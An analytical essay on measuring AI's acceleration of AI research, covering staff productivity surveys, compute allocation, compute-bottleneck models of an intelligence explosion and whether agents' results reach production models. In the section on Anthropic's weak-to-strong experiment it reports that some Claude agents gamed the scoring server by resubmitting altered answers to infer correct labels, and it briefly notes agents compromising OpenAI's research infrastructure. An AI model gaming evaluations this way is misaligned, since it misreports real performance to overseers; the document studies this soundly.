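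*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, looked for larger gains in the same data. It estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. The larger gain on tasks where developers expected AI to help supports METR's view that withheld tasks lower its estimate. Even 25 per cent is far below a doubling, but the withheld tasks may have had the largest gains.

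METR is now considering several other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. If METR set the tasks itself, developers could not withhold any, but the tasks would be less like their usual work. METR could also have each developer use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but the keenest AI users would have even more reason to refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

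A cheaper method is to estimate the speedup from records of agent sessions. METR (2026) estimated this way that seven of its technical staff completed their Claude Code tasks in January between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. The estimate leaves out work done without Claude and probably includes tasks the staff would otherwise have skipped, so METR treats these speedups as a soft upper limit on their actual uplift.

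### Anthropic's survey on replacing a researcher

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers because the model already scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests.

The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes this as a significant fault. Staff who saw a 1 per cent chance of replacement had to give the same answer as those who saw a 45 per cent chance, but a company needs to distinguish between the two to rule out a dangerous capability. METR also doubted that staff could estimate such effects well, because of the misjudgements in its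 2025 trial.

METR rated the survey's size and framing as lesser problems. With 16 respondents, a single answer moves the result by 6 percentage points. Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. It also labelled the table containing the key question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have made staff less inclined to report them.

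Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher probability than the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. People may also give more reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

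METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. Even with better wording, the survey would have been a poor measure of uplift, because AI can make researchers much faster long before it can replace one. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the research direction, which could speed up progress enormously.

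### The fourfold estimate of March 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

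The wording excludes new kinds of projects, but it could still include low-value extras within an existing project, such as a dashboard nobody would have built by hand. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, not the tasks they would have done without AI. That would move their answers towards the 3.9 in the website example.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between its current situation and one without AI in which its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, without tiring. Redwood Research considers such a gain very unlikely.

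Amdahl's law shows why a fourfold speedup is a demanding claim. For work that used to take eight hours to take two, the parts that AI doesn't speed up, such as meetings or thinking about results, must take no more than two hours, even if everything else takes no time.

The fourfold figure is also hard to square with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa's rule of thumb for how faster researchers affect overall progress, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is:

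speed-up of research and development = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power is held constant, researchers who work four times as fast speed up research and development by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. To double its pace, they must work about 3.5 times as fast. If the exponents are roughly right, the true uplift in the spring was therefore below 3.5, which is consistent with Anthropic's suspicion that its staff had guessed too high. The uplift could still have been above 2, as Kwa estimated from the eightfold rise in code.

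### The twelvefold estimate of autumn 2026

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. For its November assessment, METR drew on informal Slack polls and interviews with staff. The Indian Express reported that those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) described the same polls as estimates that the model let people work up to 12 times faster, which makes 12 a maximum rather than an average, and a measure of speed rather than productivity.

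A twelvefold speed-up of the work staff already did is very hard to believe, because it would mean that the tasks AI doesn't speed up had taken at most 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Staff may instead be counting work they would not otherwise have done. Someone could then honestly report a multiple of 12 even if the value of her work had risen much less.

According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from a company-wide speed-up. Under Greenblatt's rule, even a true twelvefold gain would make research and development only 3.9 times faster. That is still about double METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, which was that they were improving at around twice their earlier rate.

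METR nevertheless found its interviews and surveys "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace of progress, in a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The answers fit a doubling only if they are heavily discounted, and the surveys don't show how large the discount should be.

### Exaggeration and repeated questions

METR looked more closely at the seven respondents to its May survey who gave a multiple of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

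The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount such answers. If the developers' 20 per cent refers to time, they thought tasks took 80 per cent as long with AI, but the tasks took 119 per cent as long. The developers therefore overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the March figure by 1.5 gives 2.7, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, and dividing the autumn figure by 1.5 gives 8.

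This assumes that errors grow in proportion to the answers, which METR considers plausible. If people instead overstated their gains by a fixed 40 percentage points, 4 would become 3.6 and 12 would become 11.6. A trial of 16 people with early-2025 tools is not enough to determine which correction is right for Anthropic's staff in late 2026.

Asking the same question again avoids part of the problem. If people overstate their uplift by the same factor each time, the ratio between their answers is still correct. The rise from about 6 with Mythos 5 to about 12 with the newer model would then be a real doubling within months. This holds only if similar people answer the same question with similar care.

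The comparison with the fourfold figure from March is weaker, because the March figure was the median of a poll across research teams, while the autumn figure was apparently an average among users of the newest model. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the average is 12 but the median is 4. The first people to use a new model may also be the ones who gain most from AI.

METR's survey used the same wording to ask about value at three dates. The median respondent remembered a multiple of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is probably too high, or at least does not apply to everyone, since METR's trial that spring measured a slowdown. METR would like to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. It also recommends that AI companies ask about the value of employees' work from managers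 or productivity researchers, who may judge it with less bias.

Despite their flaws, the repeated answers are reasonable evidence that staff find newer models more helpful than older ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish claims little more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

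### Traces in people's behaviour

People's behavior can show that they rely on AI without anyone having to estimate a counterfactual. Some of METR's developers turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Their refusal shows that they value AI, but they may value the comfort as much as the speed.

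METR also asked its survey respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29 per cent. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefits of faster work go mainly to employers. The question was also hypothetical, and METR had to rely on an AI model's estimates of people's salaries.

The falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours and the drop in support requests are better signs of substitution, because they come from people's ordinary work. An Anthropic employee similarly said that Claude had taken over small favours colleagues used to do for each other, such as getting a script to run.

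This kind of substitution can make people underestimate the benefit of AI. Suppose a researcher would have spent ten minutes explaining a problem to a colleague, who would have taken twenty minutes to solve it. If an agent solves it with five minutes of her time, she saves five minutes and the colleague saves twenty. If asked about her own productivity, she would probably count only her own five minutes.

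However, fewer questions do not show that the agents' answers are correct, and the time saved has drawbacks. The Anthropic employee called each favour that Claude takes over "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who hears the same question from three teams may also realise that a shared tool is broken, while three agents working separately may each work around the fault and leave it in place.

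## How computing power is divided and when it limits research

A researcher who prepares experiments four times as fast also needs enough computing power to run them. An AI company has a limited number of chips, and her experiments compete for them with the company's other work.

### Four uses of the same chips

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Running agents | An agent rewrites the researcher's training program |
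| Experiments | She trains two small models to compare two ways of choosing tasks |
| Large training runs | The company trains its next main model with the better method |
| Serving customers | The finished model answers a user's question |

The $600 of tokens that OpenAI's median researcher uses each day covers only running agents, not the chips used for their experiments.

Companies could report all four uses in GPU-hours, the total hours that specialised chips called GPUs run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job this way, convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how many chips are idle. Some jobs fit two categories. For example, Dean and Larsen count a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning as inference, but a company could equally count them as training.

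The computing power that AI-driven research uses is even harder to measure. Suppose the researcher starts a training job that takes 1,000 GPU-hours. An agent, which itself uses five GPU-hours, watches the job overnight. After 400 GPU-hours of training, the agent changes a setting and restarts the job from where it stopped.

| What counts as AI-driven | GPU-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
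| The agent's own running | 5 | 0.5% |
| That, plus the job after the agent changed it | 605 | 60% |
| That, plus the whole job the agent managed | 1,005 | 100% |

Dean and Larsen's log would record which agent, if any, started each job, so this job would count as the researcher's. If she had told the agent to start the same job, all of it would count as the agent's, even though she still chose the experiment. It is easier to record who launched a job than who decided on it.

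### Anthropic's one-week sample

Anthropic reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of all its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that went to AI-driven research.

The second figure, 12 per cent, is easy to misread. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describe it as safety's share of AI-driven research.

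Together, the two figures show that AI-driven research used no more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. Safety work took 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-driven research, and that amount can't exceed the 6 per cent of all research compute that went to safety. AI-driven research could have used far less than half. If it used a quarter, safety work took 4 per cent of the rest.

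Safety work may have a higher share of compute in AI-driven research than in human-driven research because people still start the largest training runs themselves, rather than because safety researchers rely more on agents. A few such runs would greatly increase the compute that counts as human-driven capability work. One week is also a short sample, since a large run that began or ended in it could change both shares.

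Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, any work that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety, so the safety share would probably be below 6 per cent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capability work than too little. They want a definition that could support limits on AI development, and such limits would give companies a reason to relabel their work. With the same aim, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check companies' figures.

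Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to Business Today, Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A team could therefore double its safety staff without changing the 6 per cent.

### The capital share of research spending

Money puts chips and people on the same scale. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the capital share of their research spending as one sign of automation. If computing power is the only capital, then:

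capital share = spending on computing power / (spending on computing power + spending on staff)

Suppose a company spends $600 million a year on research compute and $400 million on researchers, so its capital share is 60 per cent. Agents then take over half of the researchers' work. The company cuts its spending on researchers to $200 million and spends $50 million on running the agents. The capital share rises to 76 per cent ($650 million of $850 million).

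The share would also reach 76 per cent if the company automated nothing, kept all its researchers and increased its spending on compute to $1.3 billion to train larger models. If the company did automate, but competition for talent doubled the pay of the remaining researchers, the share would stay almost flat, at 62 per cent.

The capital share of spending can also rise because computing power gets cheaper, without any automation of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and assume that AI did none of the research in those years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending.

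The measure would be more informative if companies counted the compute that runs agents separately from the compute used for experiments. Spending on agents can replace spending on researchers, whereas spending on experiments mostly pays for computation that researchers could never do by hand.

### More experiments per researcher at OpenAI

OpenAI's records of experiments per active experimenter, which peaked in August 2026, begin in January 2025. Agent use and computing power both grew over that period. The two causes are hard to separate because the number of experiments depends directly on compute:

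experiments per person = compute per person / compute per experiment

If compute per person doubles and experiments stay the same size, each person can run twice as many. With a fixed amount of compute, agents can raise the number only if experiments become smaller or use chips that would otherwise have sat idle. Publishing the compute per person and the size of a typical experiment would show how much of the rise in experiments per person cannot be explained by extra chips. But it would not show whether people could have used the extra chips without agents to prepare the experiments.

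To find that out, OpenAI would have to vary agents and compute separately. This table gives invented results, in experiments per person per month, for four randomly chosen groups of researchers.

| | Old compute budget | Doubled compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 10 | 12 |
| With agents | 13 | 20 |

OpenAI's published trend is like seeing only the rise from 10 to 20 experiments. In this example, agents alone add three experiments and compute alone adds two, but together they add ten. Half of the increase therefore comes from having both and can't be credited to either one alone.

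Researchers may refuse to give up their agents, as METR's developers did, but a company could still vary how much compute they get. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomised compute budgets for this kind of test. Researchers with agents would use only as much of the extra compute as they could find work for, and comparing teams that rely on agents to different degrees would give some idea of what agents contribute.

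### OpenAI's restrictions in August

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its unreleased model Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. According to data published by OpenAI, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculates that this rise offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

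The other models must have had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra beforehand, because a 17.2 per cent rise in their GPUs replaced 85 per cent of what Astra lost. Astra's share therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of GPUs fell by only about 2 per cent.

OpenAI concludes that when new controls apply to one use of compute, the compute remains valuable and moves to other uses. The data also suggest that other projects had been short of chips, because if OpenAI had had spare chips, those projects could have expanded without waiting for Astra's.

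However, OpenAI was still recovering from an earlier disruption. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that training relied on. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Some of the later rise in work on other models may therefore have happened anyway. OpenAI could check this by comparing the rise with the trend in the days before 7 August.

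The 85 per cent is also a share of GPUs, and the research done on them may have been less valuable than that share suggests. The figures cover only a set of reinforcement learning workloads, and from 20 July to 6 August most of the Astra-class compute in that set went to testing safety and security improvements. We can't tell how much ordinary research the August restrictions displaced, or whether the projects that took over the chips were as useful.

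The switch to other models may even have contributed to August's record number of experiments. If those models were smaller than Astra, the same GPUs could have run more experiments. Weekly data on the number and size of experiments would show whether this happened.

### The compute bottleneck

If agents keep adding research labour while the number of chips stays the same, the shortage of chips could eventually limit progress. Economists model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

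research output = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, from people and agents together. Both equal 1 at the start. Kwa used the elasticity σ for code and other work, but here it measures how easily labour can replace compute. Economists call labour and compute complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, as in Greenblatt's rule of thumb. The table shows research output when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

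| Elasticity σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The elasticity makes little difference at first. If labour grows fourfold, output grows between 1.6 and 2.3 times, depending on the elasticity. The uncertainty in today's productivity surveys could easily hide that difference. If labour grows a hundredfold, the results differ by a factor of 15. Measurements of today's modest speed-ups are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI did nearly all the work.

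Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about the size of this bottleneck. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic estimates that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research interprets this as requiring researchers to work about 40 times as fast, but guesses that five times as fast would be enough. With equal weights, Anthropic's estimate implies a σ of about 0.5 and Redwood's a σ of about 0.74. The comparison is rough because overall progress also depends on how fast a company adds chips, but a fairly small difference in σ can produce an eightfold difference in the labour needed.

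The table assumes that extra labour needs no extra chips, which isn't true of agents. Suppose agents do all the research labour and use five of a company's 100 units of research compute, leaving 95 for experiments. Running ten times as many agents takes 50 units and leaves 50 for experiments. At σ = 0.5, research output doesn't change, because the loss of experiments cancels out the gain in labour. At σ = 1, output rises 2.3-fold instead of 3.2-fold. The company could avoid the loss by diverting chips from serving customers or by reducing the compute each agent uses.

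*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI systems and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour, and states that its results don't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

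Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for a given amount of research, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute per employee rose so much that they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and staff are strong substitutes.

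Their second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models:

frontier experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. This specification gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more frontier experiments.

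The two results differ because raw compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but training a frontier model takes ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Companies bought much more compute as its price fell, which makes compute look like a substitute for labour. But the cost of frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which makes these experiments look essential to researchers.

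Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in the second specification, so the data can't show whether companies ran fewer of them as each one required more compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

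The first estimate is also sensitive to the data. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) if Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. An estimate below 1 means that compute and labour are complements rather than substitutes, yet Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar.

### Whether better research can make up for scarce compute

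Whether σ is above or below 1 matters most for what researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without any more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at this rate:

improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms so far, F is research output from the CES formula, and θ is a constant. A value of φ above 1 means that further proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms also mean more research labour. Progress then accelerates without limit under these conditions, where γ is the weight on compute:

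| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, scarce compute caps F, so progress could keep accelerating only if discoveries kept getting easier. But if they did, human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. At σ = 1, the weight on compute can determine whether an explosion happens. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the returns to research labour to about a third of their previous value, below the level an explosion requires.

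Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, who argued that compute and research labour are probably complements. If so, better software could speed up progress only until compute ran short. They knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, so they relied on evidence from other parts of the economy, where inputs are often complements. This is a reasonable starting point, but the way machines and workers combine in a factory may be a poor guide to how compute and researchers combine in AI research.

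Critics object that a low elasticity would have led to bad predictions in the past. Someone using the much smaller computers of 2012 could have assumed equal weights and a σ of 0.5. The same formula would then have implied that extra compute could at most double the research produced by the existing staff. Few researchers would accept that prediction now. The ceiling depends on the starting weights as well as on σ, and a formula fitted to a small range of inputs can fail far outside it. This doesn't mean that compute is unimportant today, and it would be equally risky to assume that labour can replace compute indefinitely.

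Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that limited compute and the months it can take to train each new model would slow progress. But it argues that plausible workarounds might still allow such an explosion. Whitfill and Wu describe ways to save compute, such as choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on small models first.

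In their second specification, such savings would raise x. If agents learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, the company could run ten times as many frontier experiments on the same chips. More labour would then relieve the bottleneck even if σ were close to zero. This depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. In Anthropic's safety project, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

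## Whether results reach production models

Production transfer happens when a company takes a result from a small or isolated experiment and adopts it in a model or system that it trains or deploys. The researcher who wanted to train mainly on half-solved tasks has so far shown only that this helps a small model. Her idea has to pass several more stages before it improves her company's main model, and it could fail at any of them.

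| Gate | How her idea could fail |
|---|---|
| It replicates | A repeat of the same test shows no gain |
| It holds at larger scale | A large model solves nearly all the tasks, so few half-solved ones remain |
| It works together with other changes | A colleague's new training method already removes the same waste |
| It survives review | Reviewers find that the new code makes training crash more often |
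| It enters the main training run | The team settles the plan for the next model before her tests finish |
| It stays there | Engineers remove it a month later because it weakens the model's writing |

If each gate lets through 70 per cent of the ideas that reach it, only 12 per cent pass all six. Agents that produce twice as many promising results will double the number adopted only if the extra results are as good as the old ones and the company can test them all at scale.

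A component that performs well alone can perform worse than expected in the complete system. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent speed up kernels, the small programs that do a model's heaviest calculations on a chip. They consider isolated kernel tests only a proxy for speed in real use, so they accepted a change only after checking it inside the whole model.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

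The Anthropic safety project in which agents outperformed two researchers was about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than they are, and having a weak model teach a strong one is a way to study that problem now.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The student learns from the teacher's answers, some of which are wrong. It might copy the mistakes, or it might use what it already knows to do better than its teacher. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

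PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5.

People chose the problem and the scoring rule. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for up to five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. They had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

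The agents had several advantages over the researchers. They started with the researchers' code for the existing methods and could also invent new ones. They spent about seven times as many hours, if the two researchers worked eight-hour days. They could also submit as often as they liked, which let them train the same method many times with different random starting points and keep the best result. The 0.97 may therefore be partly due to luck.

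Some agents also cheated. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see from the score which answer was correct. Limits on submissions stopped this only when they were too strict to be practical. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks they found. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

Tests on other kinds of data are harder to game. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, where it was about double the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The best method therefore worked beyond a single dataset, though its advantage was much smaller on code.

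For the production test, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a different set of chat preferences. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its answers using the strong model's preferences. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences on the new data were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

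Anthropic's summary describes the method that failed on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the data changed along with the model. It is good evidence that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain in production, but one failed idea isn't enough to estimate how often agents' ideas fail there. Even a clear gain would not have been enough for adoption, because a method must also run efficiently on the production team's chips and fit its existing software.

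### The follow-up on a production model

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more successful test, in which the agents worked directly on a production model. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to reduce failures such as deception. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's score on the safety tests and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's usual training, closed 72 per cent.

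Working directly on the large model removes the need to transfer results from a small one, but each experiment takes more compute. Claude developed other methods in the same project on smaller models, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. That increase is modest compared with the difference in size between a model of a few billion parameters and a frontier model.

Anthropic reports no decision to use the method behind the Opus 4.8 result in a released model. It did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo it, and it checked for damage to only a limited set of other abilities.

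### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google has reported agents' results that reached production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents an agent that improves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (code that scores each attempt). Language models then propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes.

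One of these programs is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Because the saving stays at 0.7 per cent, it raises available computing power once but doesn't make it grow faster. Only part of that power goes to AI research.

AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel in Google's frontier Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The overall gain was small because Amdahl's law implies that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time. The time needed to optimise such kernels fell by more, from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

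These results were easier to put into production than a new training method would be. A faster kernel should do the same calculation as the old one, so engineers can check its output and time it on the chips they already use. A new way of supervising a model changes what the model learns, and some of the effects may appear only after a long training run. AlphaEvolve's success is therefore weak evidence that agents can find training methods that work at scale.

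A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips (TPUs). In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though Klarna's program may have been less optimised than Gemini's to begin with.

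Google has chosen which successes to publish and doesn't say how many of AlphaEvolve's proposals its engineers rejected. Such results seem less common outside Google. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) finds that repeated improvement by language models is popular in research but not widely used in production.

### AI's contributions to frontier training in 2026

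There is little public evidence that agents have originated important changes to how frontier models learn. In April 2026, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

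In the first weeks of internal use, staff also claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out. Enthusiastic first reports are therefore a poor basis for counting AI's contributions.

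By November, Anthropic's models had improved, but the way they contributed had apparently not changed completely. In a passage that Zvi quotes, METR says it learned that AI was speeding up the company's research mainly by assisting people, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

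AI may still have had a substantial effect on the models Anthropic trains. If agents let people test ten ideas in the time they used to need for one, more good ideas may reach the main training run, even if every idea comes from a person. A count of changes that AI originated would miss this effect.

### Counting adopted changes

A company could measure transfer by listing every change it adopts in its main models and recording where each came from, how much it helped and whether it was still in use some months later. The table shows invented results for one year, with the gain expressed as the training compute a change saves for the same model performance.

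| Origin | Ideas tested | Adopted | Average gain | In use after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People had the idea and tested it | 30 | 6 | 1.5% | 5 |
| People had the idea, agents tested it | 100 | 10 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Agents had the idea and tested it | 400 | 4 | 0.3% | 2 |

Agents' own ideas account for 75 per cent of the ideas tested, 20 per cent of the changes adopted and 7 per cent of the total gain. Their share of the gain falls to 4 per cent after six months, assuming the surviving changes were of average size. A company that reported only the number of tests would make agents look like the main source of its progress.

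The gains are hard to measure because training a frontier model twice, with and without a change, would cost too much. The company would have to estimate most of them from smaller runs. Gains also overlap when changes remove some of the same waste. Two changes that each save 10 per cent alone might save only 12 per cent together. The company should therefore also test the whole set of changes against the previous training method.

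A change that disappears after three months may have failed, or a better one may have replaced it. The list should give the reason, since a replaced change may have been useful while it lasted and led to its successor. The list should also include each change only once. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that an AlphaEvolve circuit would go into an upcoming TPU, and in 2026 that one had gone into its next generation of TPUs. Someone counting from these announcements could count the same circuit twice.

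### Dividing credit between people and agents

Many changes have several origins, so they don't fit neatly into the table's categories. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small programs that detect what a model is processing from its internal activity. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs, while the researchers built the test environment, examined why results on new data lagged behind and fixed problems before running larger searches. In both of the programs the researchers chose, AlphaEvolve had independently found something like a design called MultiMax. If people already had that design, finding it demonstrated AlphaEvolve's ability but gave them little they would otherwise have lacked.

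A record of who wrote the final code can also omit human work on defining the goal. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

Asking what would have happened without each contributor doesn't settle how to divide the credit. Suppose a person's question and an agent's search together save 1 per cent of training compute, and neither would have saved anything alone. Removing either one would lose the whole saving, but crediting each with the full 1 per cent would add up to 2 per cent. One could credit each with half, but that would be a convention rather than a finding about who did more.

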